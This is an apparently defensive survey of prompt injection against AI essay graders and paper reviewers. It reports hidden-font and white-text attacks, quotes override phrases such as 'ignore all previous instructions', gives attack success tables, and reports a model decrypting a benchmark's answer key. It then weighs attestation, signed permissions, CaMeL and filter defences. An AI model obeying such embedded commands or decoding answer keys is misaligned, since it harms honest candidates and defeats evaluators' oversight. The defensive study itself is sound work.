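Grading is one of the hardest tasks to defend against prompt injection, because the person being judged writes the untrusted text and gains if the model misjudges it. The injected text is also certain to be read, since an examination board has to read every essay, whereas a command planted in a web page works only if an agent visits the page. A successful attack on a grader is also hard to detect. If an injected command makes an email assistant send a file to a stranger, software can block the message, but any mark from 0 to 20 is a normal output for an essay grader. A small change in the score may be enough. If a funder can pay for ten projects, an extra half point may move a proposal from eleventh place to tenth, and an applicant who did nothing wrong loses the funding.

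### Hidden instructions in papers under review

Most measurements of this attack come from academic peer review, where authors have already tried it. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cites reports in *Nature* of manuscripts with hidden requests for a positive review, and notes that ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, now treats such requests as research misconduct. Authors submit their manuscripts as PDFs, which can contain hidden text. *When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025) notes that the tools that convert a PDF for a model often pass on hidden text and metadata along with the visible words.

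Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, tested GPT-5-mini on 1,441 papers from the ICLR and NeurIPS conferences. They used a doctored font that displays different letters from those stored in the file, so a person sees harmless text while the model reads a command to give a positive review and mention no negatives. The average score rose from 6.86 to 7.21 out of 10. ICLR's scale has no 7, so a rise of 0.35 there could mean that about one paper in six went from 6 to 8 while the rest stayed the same.

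A more specific command worked better. When the hidden text included a command to assign 10 out of 10, GPT-5-mini gave that score to 30 per cent of papers, although it had never done so without the command. The older GPT-4o-mini gave it to nearly 57 per cent.

Li and colleagues used the same font trick on 898 papers and 12 models, with a single command at the top of each paper to ignore all previous instructions and give only a positive review. They looked at the papers that each model had originally scored below 8. These are the shares whose score then rose, for six of the models:

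| Model | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.4% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 78.4% | 52.6% | 35.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 73.3% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 20.2% | 10.2% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.0% | 13.3% | 8.8% |

The model's maker seems to matter more than its age. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Google released in May 2026, did no better than Gemini 3 Flash. On GPT-5.4, the command raised at most 5 per cent of these papers to a score of 8 or more, compared with 63 to 69 per cent on Gemini 3 Flash.

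The low figures may partly be noise, because Li and colleagues selected papers for their low scores, and some of those scores would probably have risen on a second run anyway. A control run with a harmless hidden sentence would have shown how many. But the test used one stock command without adapting it, and the results for GPT-5-mini suggest that better wording would do more damage. Placement also matters. When the command was at the end of the paper, it raised 91 per cent of scores on Gemini 3 Flash.

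Averages can also hide the effect of an injection. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) inserted manipulative text into 50 rejected papers and tested four review systems on them. One system's average score rose from 6.68 to 8.00. The average from their own system, built on Claude Sonnet 4, rose only from 6.44 to 6.70. That small rise is weak evidence of resistance, because the system detected the hidden text in only 8 of the 50 papers and treated most of those as serious ethical violations. If each of the eight lost three points, the other 42 must have gained about 0.9 on average.

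### A signed record of how a proposal was graded

Funders want to hide their criteria from applicants, who might otherwise tailor their proposals to the model. But a rejected applicant may reasonably want evidence that the funder applied the criteria it had adopted. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a design to meet both needs. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, which is protected hardware that can prove which program it is running, and produces a signed record for each proposal. A human panel makes the final decision. Bicakci reports no prototype or measurements.

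Before grading starts, the agency signs and publishes a manifest with digests of the approved model, criteria, prompt template and software. This commits the agency to its criteria without revealing them. Short criteria would need random text added before hashing, since an outsider could otherwise guess the wording and check it against the digest.

When a proposal arrives, ordinary software outside the protected environment hashes the original file. It then goes through every layer of the file, including metadata, comments and revision history, keeps only the section structure and the text a person could read, and hashes this normalised version too.

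The same software looks for injection attempts. It removes invisible characters, such as zero-width spaces and codes that reverse text direction. It also searches for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" or "assign maximum score", for metadata that contains instructions, and for unusually dense white space, which may come from white text on a white page. It lists everything it finds in a report. Bicakci intends the signed record to include this report, but his formula omits it. An agency should add the report's digest to the record, or someone could later edit the report to hide a warning.

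Next, the processor hashes the model, criteria, prompt template and software as they load, and signs the result together with a fresh number from the verifier. An independent body compares this measurement with the manifest. Inside the protected environment, the program confirms that the cleaned proposal matches its logged digest, joins it to the system prompt and criteria, and runs the model. Finally, it signs the record

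E = {H_orig, H_can, H_I, H_O, M, A, τ, O}.

Here H_orig and H_can are the digests of the original and cleaned proposal, and H_I and H_O are the digests of the model's full input and its output. M is the measurement, A is the processor's signed attestation, τ is a timestamp from a trusted authority, and O is the output, with scores and reasons. The program creates the signing key inside the environment, and the attestation authenticates the key. The agency then adds the signed record to a log designed so that auditors can detect any later deletion or change.

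An auditor can use the record to confirm that the approved model ran with the approved criteria, and that nobody has changed the scores since. This matters because a model's scores depend heavily on its instructions. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-mini gave an 8 to half of the ICLR papers when its prompt included reference papers for comparison. With an instruction to assume that most submissions were mediocre or flawed, it gave an 8 to only 7 per cent. An insider who can edit the evaluation prompt may therefore have much more influence than an author who hides a stock command in a paper.

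The design has two gaps that an agency should close. First, the cleaning happens outside the protected environment, and the manifest doesn't cover the software that does it. A dishonest official could use a version that drops a proposal's best paragraph, and the protected program would grade what was left. An auditor could discover this by cleaning the original file again and comparing digests, but only with the exact software the agency was supposed to use. The agency could add that software to the manifest or run it inside the protected environment.

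The record also doesn't show how many times the model ran. Models often give different scores on repeated runs, so an official could have a friend's proposal graded five times and log only the best result, and every signature would still be valid. The program could make this less useful by deriving the model's random choices from the proposal's digest, so that repeated runs would give nearly the same scores.

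### The right criteria and the right score

Even with both gaps closed, the record would show only how the agency produced a score. Let f(r, x) be the score that the model gives to submission x under criteria r. The hardware and signatures provide evidence that the recorded score s satisfies

s = f(r, x).

But suppose the applicant added a sentence d to an honest submission x₀. To know that the sentence didn't sway the score, the agency would need to know that

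f(r, x₀ + d) = f(r, x₀).

Nothing in the record is relevant to this second equation. The digest of the model's input even helps to prove that the model read the injected sentence. An agency could run the model with and without a suspicious sentence and compare the scores, but it would first have to find the sentence. It would also have to decide whether the sentence was an injection or part of the argument, since removing a good argument should lower the score.

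In most of the paper, Bicakci separates attestation from the quality of the evaluation, stating that attestation "does not prove that an evaluation is fair or scientifically correct". A model can also judge poorly when nobody attacks it, and attestation would still certify its scores. Without any injection, GPT-5-mini gave 479 of 500 rejected ICLR papers a score high enough for acceptance, by a threshold that Zhu and colleagues derived from human reviewers' scores.

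Protection against injection therefore depends on the cleaning and screening, which are ordinary filters. They would struggle to catch the command hidden by the doctored font because it consists of normal letters. The checks for invisible characters and white space would miss it, and ordinary text extraction would keep it. A search for known phrases would catch the stock wording but could miss a paraphrase. It might also flag a legitimate proposal for research on prompt injection.

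A better check would be to turn each page into an image, read the words from the image and compare them with the extracted text. Two experiments give this idea some support. Teo and colleagues say their system made its eight detections partly because it received each paper as both images and text, and the injected words didn't appear in the images. For *Too Easily Fooled?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) put white text into PDFs of simple arithmetic questions, and none of the models could detect it in screenshots of two of the files.

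This would not help against a sentence that everyone can see. In a small test by Guo and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 usually ignored a command in white text but often obeyed the same command in black. When they added a line to the prompt telling the model to ignore such instructions, it again answered correctly on the single questions they retested, but those questions were as easy as 1 + 2, and a grader's task has no such obvious right answer.

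A signed record could still deter cheating. To punish an author for hidden text, a conference must show that the text was in the submitted file. The digest of the original shows that the file hasn't changed since the agency hashed it, but an accused applicant could claim that the agency added the line before hashing the file. If applicants signed their files when they submitted them, this claim would be much less believable.

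### Keeping test questions out of training data

When cryptography protects the questions used to test a model, its purpose is to keep the answers from the model until the test is over, not to stop prompt injection. Suppose the examination board has 200 old essays with marks agreed by senior examiners, and tests its grader by comparing the model's marks with theirs. If the essays and marks were in the model's training data, the model might repeat marks it had learned, and the board would overestimate how well the model grades.

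Researchers often publish benchmarks so that others can repeat the tests, but developers collect training data from the same public web. Some publishers therefore put a marker string, a long random sequence of characters, in every file and ask developers to exclude any document that contains it. If a model can later complete the string from its first half, it has almost certainly trained on a page that contained it, though perhaps not on the questions themselves. A marker string only works if developers cooperate, and it fails when someone copies the questions to a forum without it.

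Publishers can also encrypt the questions and answers and print the key beside them. In a simple version, software combines each byte p of the text with a byte k of the key by XOR, an operation that undoes itself:

c = p ⊕ k, and p = c ⊕ k.

Encrypting test items with a published key doesn't keep them secret, because anyone can use the key to decrypt them, but it does prevent accidental copying. A program that gathers web pages for training copies the encrypted characters without decrypting them, so the training data contains what looks like noise. An ordinary web search for the text of a question won't find the file either. A developer who trains on the decrypted answers can hardly claim to have done so by mistake.

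An agent that can browse the web and run code can recognise a question's style, find the benchmark it comes from, and follow the published instructions to decrypt it in a few lines of code. According to OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), a model has already identified the benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. A stronger cipher would not prevent this while the key is public.

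The answers are safer if the organisation that runs the test keeps them, or at least the decryption key, on a server the model can't reach, and scores the model's replies there. The questions are harder to protect, because the company hosting the model may also be able to read them. Schnabl and colleagues (2025), whose work Bicakci extends, proposed running safety benchmarks inside a trusted execution environment, so that outsiders can verify which model took which test. A publisher could use the same hardware to hide the questions from the host, if the attested program deletes them afterwards. The auditor chooses the questions in such a test, so the design doesn't have to deal with a hostile author, whereas a grant evaluation does.

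### The essay grader with every measure in place

Suppose the board now publishes a manifest before the examination, cleans and screens every essay, grades in a trusted execution environment, logs a signed record of each mark, and keeps its 200 test essays encrypted with an unpublished key.

In case (a), the essay contains a plain sentence asking for full marks, which the cleaning leaves in because a person can read it. The screening may catch the words "full marks" and send the essay to a human examiner. If the candidate instead writes that examiners generally place this line of argument in the top band, the essay will probably pass the screening. If the model then gives 17 for an essay worth 13, the protected program signs the 17. The test essays help only if the board adds sentences like this to some of them and checks whether the marks change. The log makes the damage easier to repair,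 because once the board learns of a new trick, it can search the essays it has kept and have people regrade any that use it.

In case (c), someone at the hosting company adds a line to the evaluation prompt that favours one school. The measurement no longer matches the manifest, so the board rejects the marks. The intruder could instead add the line to the essays before the protected program receives them, but an auditor who cleaned the originals again would find the difference. The remaining danger is that someone adds the line before the board signs the manifest, since the hardware would then enforce the tampered criteria. Bicakci recommends that an independent body hold the manifest. That body would also have to read the criteria, because a digest doesn't show whether they are fair.

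In case (d), the candidate asks the model to repeat its instructions, and the protected environment doesn't stop the model from doing so. He may not even need a conversation: if he includes a request in his essay for the grader to list the marking criteria in its comments, and the board returns those comments, he gets the criteria with a valid signature attached. Giving candidates a separate model for their questions wouldn't prevent this, so the board should also withhold the grader's comments. If it doesn't plan to reuse the criteria, it can publish them after the examination, along with any random text it added before hashing, so that every candidate can check them against the digest in the manifest.

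## Cryptographic checks on what the model does

Most of the defences so far try to protect the text that a model reads or influence how it responds. Another option is to accept that the model may be fooled and limit what it can do. The model only proposes an action, such as sending an email, and a separate program checks that a permission covers the action before carrying it out. Nothing in an essay can change the result of that check, as long as the essay can't influence the permission.

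Suppose the examination board gives its essay grader two more tools, one for emailing feedback to candidates and one for changing records in the board's database. A candidate writes in his essay that the grader should send the marking criteria to a friend and raise last year's mark to 20. The model may treat this as part of its task and propose both actions. A program that allows emails only to candidates' registered addresses, and changes only to this session's records, will block both.

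### A permission attached to each prompt

*Encrypted Prompt* (Chan, 2025) adds a short delimited block to every user prompt. The block has a permission field, which states which actions the model may currently take, and a key field, which holds a public key meant to reveal whether anyone has altered the permission. The permission can be a single level (level 1 might allow reading and level 2 writing), a list with a yes or no for each tool, or a graph of which tools may follow which. The developer's software sets the permission according to circumstances, such as whether the user has entered a password in the last five minutes.

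The server reads the block before the model processes the prompt. When the model proposes a tool call, the server runs it if the permission covers it. Otherwise, the server refuses or asks the user for further proof of identity. In one of Chan's examples, a user asks for a recipe from a cooking site, and the page contains an instruction to email the user's password to a stranger. The permission covers reading web pages but not sending email, so the user gets the recipe and the server blocks the email.

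Despite the name, the paper doesn't describe encrypting anything. The server finds the private key for the stated permission and checks that it matches the public key in the block. As described, this check works like a password for each permission, because anyone who has seen a block with a high permission could copy its permission and public key into another prompt and the keys would still match. A signature over the permission, user, session and expiry time would prevent this. Chan lists several signature algorithms as options but doesn't specify what they would sign.

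Chan reports no experiment but works through three scenarios, with a malicious user, a malicious web page and a misbehaving model. In each, the server blocks the harmful call. The lack of an experiment matters less than it would for a defence that depends on the model, because checking the same call against the same list always gives the same result. An experiment could still have shown how often the permissions block legitimate work and how much harm an attacker can do within them.

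### Harm within the permission

Chan acknowledges that the method can't stop harmful actions that the permission allows. If an injection makes the model request private data that the permission lets it read, the call goes ahead.

For the essay grader this is the main problem. Any mark from 0 to 20 could be right, so the permission must allow them all. In case (a), where the essay asks for full marks, the model proposes a 17 for an essay worth 13, and the server enters it. If P is the set of actions that the permission allows and I is the set that the board would actually want, the check guarantees only that the action belongs to P. The attacker can still aim for anything in

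P ∖ I,

the permitted actions that the board doesn't want. If each essay has one right mark, that leaves 20 of the 21 possible marks.

The board can make P smaller by restricting the details of each call as well as the choice of tool. For example, the permission for an essay might let the model enter one mark, for the candidate who wrote it, in a blank field. The essay then can't affect last year's mark or anybody else's. It can still affect its own mark, because the board has asked the model to decide it.

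### Permissions that can only shrink

Agents often split a task into smaller ones and write new prompts for them, and an injection can influence what they write. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, sign every such prompt and attach a policy to it. An authenticated prompt is a record

P = (text, id, parent, policy, σ),

where σ is the agent's signature over a hash of the other fields and some metadata. Each new prompt also carries the text and signature of its parent, the prompt it came from, and of the root, the user's original request.

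A policy lists allowed resources A, denied resources D and limits such as "read only". When an agent derives a new prompt, its software combines the parent's policy with those of the tool and the organisation:

A_child = A_parent ∩ A_tool ∩ A_org

D_child = D_parent ∪ D_tool ∪ D_org

It also applies the tightest of the limits. A new prompt can therefore lose rights but never gain them.

Suppose the board's root prompt allows the grader to enter this session's marks and denies access to last year's. The grader asks a second agent to look up a candidate's details, and an instruction in the essay causes that agent to try to raise last year's mark. The software in front of the database verifies the signature on the call, finds last year's records on the denied list, and rejects the call.

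Rajagopalan and Rao prove four theorems: rights never grow from one prompt to the next, a resource denied at one step stays denied at every later step, no chain of prompts exceeds a set length, and nothing the root denies becomes available further down the chain. The first two follow directly from the set operations, because the intersection A ∩ B can't contain anything outside A. The length limit holds because the software rejects longer chains, and the last theorem is a special case of the second.

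The proofs are sound but easy, so the protection depends mostly on their assumptions. Attackers must not be able to forge signatures or take over the registry of agents' public keys, and model providers must return unaltered output. Every call must pass through the checking software. The most important assumption is that each new policy is the intersection of the earlier ones.

The published verification algorithm doesn't check this last assumption. It verifies the caller's signature, then combines the policy attached to the call with those of the tool and the organisation, without comparing the attached policy with the parent's. An attacker-controlled agent with its own signing key could therefore attach a broader policy than it inherited, and only the tool's and the organisation's policies would still restrict it. Rajagopalan and Rao claim that even such an agent can't gain rights, but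 their proof assumes that agents never broaden the policies they inherit. One of their examples checks the parent's signature, which would show that the parent is genuine but not that the child's policy is narrower. The verifier could prevent this by obtaining the parent's signed policy and comparing it with the child's.

A policy also protects only what it names. One of the paper's example rules denies access to any file with "credential" in its name, so it would not protect a list of passwords in "notes.txt". Rajagopalan and Rao call policy writing their biggest limitation.

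Authenticated context, the other half of the design, protects the agent's stored history. After each call, the software computes

Hₙ₊₁ = SHA-256(Hₙ ‖ σ ‖ r),

where Hₙ is the previous hash, σ the signature on the call and r its result. If someone later inserts a line into the history to say that an examiner approved a change of mark, the hashes no longer match. Each signed call also includes a sequence number that must match the current one, which stops replays. But if the candidate puts the same line in his essay, it enters the history properly, as part of the result of reading the essay, and every hash is correct.

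The history can also hold attestations, which are signed statements that a particular step has taken place. The board could require one from a human examiner before its software changes an existing mark. A candidate who claims in his essay that an examiner has approved the change still can't produce the signed attestation. This part of the design would probably help the board most.

### The tests behind "100% detection"

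Rajagopalan and Rao report that their design detected every attack, with no false alarms, across six categories that they describe as exhaustive. The paper shows one representative attack for each category. An unfinished appendix lists 24 variants but gives no separate results for them. The paper also omits the number of harmless requests tested.

Even detecting all 24 variants would be limited evidence. If the variants were a random sample of possible attacks, the true miss rate could still be as high as 12 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, since 0.88²⁴ is about 0.05. But the designers of the defence chose the variants, so they were not a random sample.

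The claim that an attacker would have to break the cryptography doesn't apply to all six categories either. The design counters requests that drift gradually towards something forbidden by having a language model score how far each action departs from the original request. An attacker could try to mislead that model too. The appendix describes a vote among three models for one variant, but the main text lists this vote as future work.

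A companion paper by the same team, *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026), reports 100 per cent detection in 174 test cases, which repeat 11 attack patterns and 18 variants across different agent frameworks. In the paper's classification, ordinary policy rules stop ten of the 11 patterns, including prompt injection, and cryptography stops only session fixation, in which an attacker gets a victim to use a session the attacker already knows. In one worked example, a model compromised by prompt injection tries to read a file of credentials. Its request has a valid signature, but a policy blocks it.

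The checks take under a millisecond for a local call, although a language-model check adds 150 to 500 milliseconds. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, whose platform runs the authenticated prompts, so he has a commercial interest in these results. An independent test would be stronger evidence.

### A signed record of who delegated the task

When one agent passes work to another, the last agent in the chain may have no way of knowing whether a person ever approved it. Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, proposes a signed token that travels with the task. The token identifies the person and states in plain language what they authorised, and it can also list permitted tools and a maximum number of handovers. Each agent then adds an entry, called a hop, with a summary of what it is about to do. The signature on hop n is

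σₙ = Sign(K, [σ₀, h₁, …, hₙ₋₁, uₙ]),

where K is the signing key, σ₀ the signature on the original authorisation, h₁ to hₙ₋₁ the earlier signed hops, and uₙ the new hop before signing. Nobody without the key can rewrite an earlier hop unnoticed, because every later signature covers it.

A recipient checks the version, the expiry time, the original signature, the numbering of the hops, each hop's signature, the number of handovers and the session. These checks need no network connection and take less than 2 milliseconds for ten hops. Dalugoda cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, which found cryptographic request signing in only one of 30 deployed agent systems.

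Dalugoda says that HDP does not prevent prompt injection "at the semantic level". If the essay leads the grader to raise last year's mark, the grader can add a genuine hop with a harmless summary, such as "updating the candidate's record", and the token passes all seven checks. HDP also records the scope of the authorisation but does not enforce it. A token for marking this session's essays would also verify on a call that deletes them, unless the database's own software compares the call with the scope.

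The token is more useful after an incident, when investigators want to know who authorised what. Even then, version 0.1 is seriously limited because the issuer's key signs every hop, so a signature shows that the issuer recorded the hop but not which agent was responsible. Dalugoda, who works for Helixar, the software's publisher, plans separate keys for agents in the next version.

A token still verifies after its last few hops are removed, just as a shortened signed conversation does, contrary to Dalugoda's claim that removing any hop makes verification fail.

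### Signed purchases and unsigned decisions

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signatures to let agents shop and pay on a user's behalf. The user signs an intent, such as a request for running shoes in a certain size. The merchant signs the cart the agent assembled, and the user's wallet signs the payment. According to AP2's security document, injections will sometimes succeed against agents, and limits in the signed documents are meant to contain the damage.

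In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026), merchants' product descriptions misled shopping agents while every signature stayed valid. On the model that AP2's sample agents use by default, one kind of description got the agent to look up another user's payment methods in 90 per cent of 50 attempts. In 56 per cent of 50 attempts, another kind produced a cart that didn't match the listing. These rates come from the last of three rounds of rewording, and in the first round they were 32 and 14 per cent. On that model's successor, false factual claims about the products led the agent to recommend a more expensive one in 73 per cent of 90 attempts. Some models were harder to mislead, and Claude Opus 5 recommended the more expensive product in only 1.2 per cent of cases.

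The paper's defence, A-VIP, has a separate check for each of these problems. The first covers the lookup of payment methods. In AP2's sample code, the agent supplies the account's email address, so injected text can make it supply someone else's. With A-VIP, the agent sends only its session number, and the wallet's software works out which user is logged in. Injected text can still ask for another user's account, but the call has no field for naming one. The software then returns a single-use token tied to that session, a hash of the cart, the merchant who may redeem it, a one-time number and an expiry time.

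Louck and colleagues used a model checker, a program that explores a system's possible states, to confirm that the agent and merchant never see the account's identifier, only the named merchant can redeem the token, the cart must match the hash, and each token works once. They note that an ordinary access check at the wallet would also stop the agent from reading other users' accounts. The token adds protection against reuse with a different merchant or cart.

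The second check compares the cart with what the agent displayed. When the agent displays products, its software records each one's identifier, price and currency. A-VIP accepts a signed cart only if every line matches this record, the quantity is no more than the user asked for, the currency is one used in the listing, and the lines add up to the total. If a product was displayed at $349 and the cart charges $401.35, the check fails, whatever reason the merchant gives. The payment must also go to the merchant who displayed the product. Tax and delivery can appear as separate lines if the listing showed them or the user authorised them.

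These checks compare numbers and identities, so an attacker can't get round them by rewording a description. The comparison with the listing also catches extra items that a simple spending limit would miss. Louck and colleagues tried such a limit on 597 carts with an unrequested extra item, and it accepted all of them because the total hadn't changed.

But the same checks rejected none of 68 carts in which a false claim had led the agent to choose a more expensive product, because each cart contained a real product at its displayed price. For these cases, A-VIP asks the user to confirm any product that costs more than the cheapest one that meets the request. This rule necessarily flagged all 68 carts, since the promoted product was always more expensive. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a more expensive product where the user had set no budget, but none of the eight where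 the user had set one.

Louck and colleagues say that setting a budget removes these interruptions without reducing the protection, but this is doubtful because, by their own description, a budget turns the question off. With a budget of $400, a false claim could move a user from a $250 product to a $349 one without the user being asked. When the question does appear, it helps only if the user reads it and doesn't believe the same claim.

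This problem is even harder for the essay grader, because there is no equivalent of the cheapest suitable product. The board could have an examiner confirm every mark above 16, but the examiner would then have to review every good essay.

### CaMeL: tracking data without signatures

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, controls an agent's actions without signing anything. It uses two models. The planner sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no untrusted text, and writes a short program. For the essay grader, the program might be:

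```
essay = read_essay(candidate=203)
mark  = reader("Mark this essay out of 20", essay)
enter_mark(candidate=203, mark=mark)
```

The second model, the "reader", processes the essay but can't use tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where every value came from, and checks the operator's policies before each tool call. The essay can't add a step that emails the criteria to a friend, because the planner finished the program before either model had seen the essay. A policy could also require the candidate number to come from the board's own list rather than from an essay.

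The essay can still influence the mark. If it causes the reader to return 17 instead of 13, the interpreter follows the program and enters 17. An injection can also affect which of the program's existing branches runs. If the board's program sends suspected plagiarism to an examiner and marks everything else automatically, the essay may affect which happens.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL's protection can fail when agents work together. Suppose the grader asks a second agent to send some feedback and includes the text in its request. The second agent's planner treats the whole request as a trusted instruction from its user. If the feedback repeats a command from the untrusted essay, the planner may add that command to its program, even though both agents follow CaMeL's rules.

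Peters-Gill and colleagues fix this by giving each request two parts. The receiving planner reads the instruction, while the values travel separately, and its program can use them without the planner seeing them. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They tested both versions on tasks split among several agents, with 949 attempted injections for each model and setting. These are the attack success rates:

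| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the benchmark's attacks may have been too weak, since stronger adaptive attacks have succeeded against every leading model in other tests. The zeros in the last column are more reliable because the interpreter prevents an injection from adding steps, however the attacker words it.

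This protection makes agents less capable. On 112 professional tasks from another benchmark, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Extending it across agents lowered the rate by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest. Louck and colleagues report a loss of only several points in the original CaMeL work. Part of the difficulty is that the planner must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of each tool's output format. They also ran these tests without policies, so the success rate may fall further if an operator adds some.

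CaMeL also uses more tokens and takes longer to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, the median task under CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with no defence. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters, partly because the programs it writes are longer than ordinary tool calls.

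### What signatures add

CaMeL doesn't need signatures because one trusted interpreter controls every step. The interpreter stores a record of each value's origin in its own memory, which the essay can't alter. As with signed prompts, having the interpreter check its own signature would add almost nothing. Chan likewise drops the key field when the model runs on the user's own device, because the permission no longer has to travel to a server.

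Within one organisation, signatures become useful when a permission leaves the trusted program, for example if an examiner's approval waits in a shared queue over a weekend.

Cryptographic checks on a model's actions are most useful between organisations. Suppose a university keeps its own admissions records, and an exam board's agent asks it to change a candidate's mark. The university can't inspect the board's interpreter, so it can't confirm a message saying that an examiner approved the change. If the board signs a permission, the university can verify it with the board's public key. The permission should name the candidate, the old and new marks, the university, an expiry time and a one-time number, so that nobody can use the permission twice or for another candidate. A MAC would be less suitable because either side could have made it.

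The same applies to labels that mark a value as untrusted. The interpreter can enforce them inside one system, but if the board's agent sends feedback to an agent at the university, the university needs evidence that the labels are genuine and that nobody removed one on the way.

An instruction can be wrong even if it has a valid signature from the right organisation. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, give an example in which a policy approves a payment to a merchant identified by a short name, and another program must replace that name with an account number. If the program inserts an attacker's account and signs the result, the signature is valid but shows only that this program wrote the instruction. In their design, a trusted directory must also sign the link between the name and the account. The verifier then checks that the approved name and the final account match that link,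 that each program was authorised for its role, and that the permission is current and unused.

Zheng and Yang simulated 2,560 attacks based on 32 kinds of fault, and none caused a harmful action under their design. The best of the incomplete designs they compared let 65.6 per cent of them through. Their design also completed all 700 harmless tasks and referred all 200 ambiguous ones for a decision, and the whole process took a median of 7.17 milliseconds. Zheng and Yang, who founded the company ZAST.AI, chose the faults to exercise the checks they had built. They therefore describe the results as tests of whether the software meets its specification, not as an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed.

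They also rely on the trusted sources being accurate. Suppose an essay misleads the grader into raising a mark from 13 to 17, and the board's software signs a permission for the higher mark. The university will find the signature valid and the permission current, and will enter the 17.

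## Comparison with filters and instruction hierarchies

A signed permission can't stop a sentence in an essay from raising the mark, because the grader still reads the sentence and decides how to treat it. Two common defences address that step without a cryptographic key. A filter inspects text and removes or blocks what looks like an attack. An instruction hierarchy is a ranking of sources that developers train a model to respect, so that the board's instructions take priority over anything in an essay.

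### Asking a second model to find the injection

Many filters are classifiers, small models that developers train on examples of ordinary text and of attacks. Examples include PIGuard and Meta's PromptGuard. According to *PISmith* (2026), PIGuard includes a measure to reduce false alarms. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an ordinary language model with no special training. This guard model checks each new piece of text, such as an email that an agent has just opened, and copies out any injection it finds. Models often change spacing or punctuation when they copy, so the software searches the original text for the same words in the same order, with anything between them. It deletes the match and passes the rest to the agent.

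The test ran an agent built on GPT-4.1 through AgentDojo, using 629 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. It tried four stock phrasings of each attack and counted the attacker's goal as achieved if any of them worked.

| Guard | False alarms | Missed injections | Attackers' goals achieved | Users' tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.53% | 64.27% |
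| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 | 11.24% | 15.74% | 6.84% | 51.35% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4o | 0.07% | 0.23% | 0.47% | 68.68% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% | 0% | 72.02% |
| PromptArmor with o4-mini | 0.34% | 0.47% | 0.08% | 76.35% |
| DeBERTa, a trained classifier | 28.41% | 22.03% | 18.92% | 29.73% |

The GPT-4.1 agent carried out more than half of the attackers' goals, but the same model detected almost all injections when used only to detect them. Detecting an injection on request seems much easier than ignoring one during another task.

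A guard model's error rates also depend on how its task is defined. GPT-3.5 did not recognise the term "prompt injection", and without a definition it missed 60 per cent of injections but raised false alarms on only 0.06 per cent of clean texts. With a definition, it missed far fewer injections but raised far more false alarms.

Shi, Zhu and colleagues also ran a program that rewrote attacks using feedback from the defended agent. Its five best templates achieved 0.34 per cent of the attackers' goals. This result is encouraging, but the program was only one kind of attacker, and its templates were also weaker than usual without the defence. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SecInfer*, found that defences which clean the prompt, including PromptArmor, were only marginally effective, particularly against attacks that a program had optimised. They were promoting a rival method, in which a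 model answers several times and software picks the answer that best fits the task, but two of them had also worked on PromptArmor and so had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

The essay grader is a harder case for a guard than AgentDojo. In AgentDojo, the injected text is typically an instruction unrelated to the user's task, such as sending an email, and the guard can detect the mismatch. In case (a), the candidate asks for full marks, which is related to the task of marking. A guard would probably still catch an explicit request, but it would have much more trouble with text that contains no command.

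Deleting text from an essay is also risky. The search allows anything between the matched words, so the deletion could remove part of the candidate's argument, and he would lose marks. A board would do better to send flagged essays to an examiner.

### One false alarm in a hundred

A false alarm rate of 1 per cent sounds low, but its effect depends on how many texts contain an injection. Suppose the board receives 10,000 essays, ten of which contain one, and the filter also misses 1 per cent of injections. It will flag about 100 of the 9,990 honest essays and nearly all of the ten dishonest ones. Only about 9 per cent of the flagged essays will then contain an injection. In general, that share is

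πc / (πc + (1 − π)f),

where π is the proportion of essays with an injection, c the proportion of injections that the filter catches, and f the false alarm rate. If 1,000 of the essays contained an injection, the share would be 92 per cent with exactly the same filter.

At GPT-4.1's measured rate of 0.56 per cent, the board would wrongly flag about 56 honest essays, and at GPT-4o's 0.07 per cent, about seven. But those rates come from simulated emails, calendars and bank records, and essays contain rhetorical commands ("consider the alternative") that might set off more alarms. Reviewing 100 false alarms at five minutes each would take an examiner a little over eight hours, which is manageable for a board. A user whose agent reads 10,000 web pages a day can't be expected to review 100 warnings daily.

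A small classifier used as a filter can also miss an injection written in Base64 or a rare language that it doesn't understand but the main model does. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, an automated search tried Base64, other encodings, misspellings and several languages without anyone suggesting them. The operator could block everything the filter can't read, but this would also block legitimate documents that contain code or foreign quotations.

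### Training a model to rank its sources

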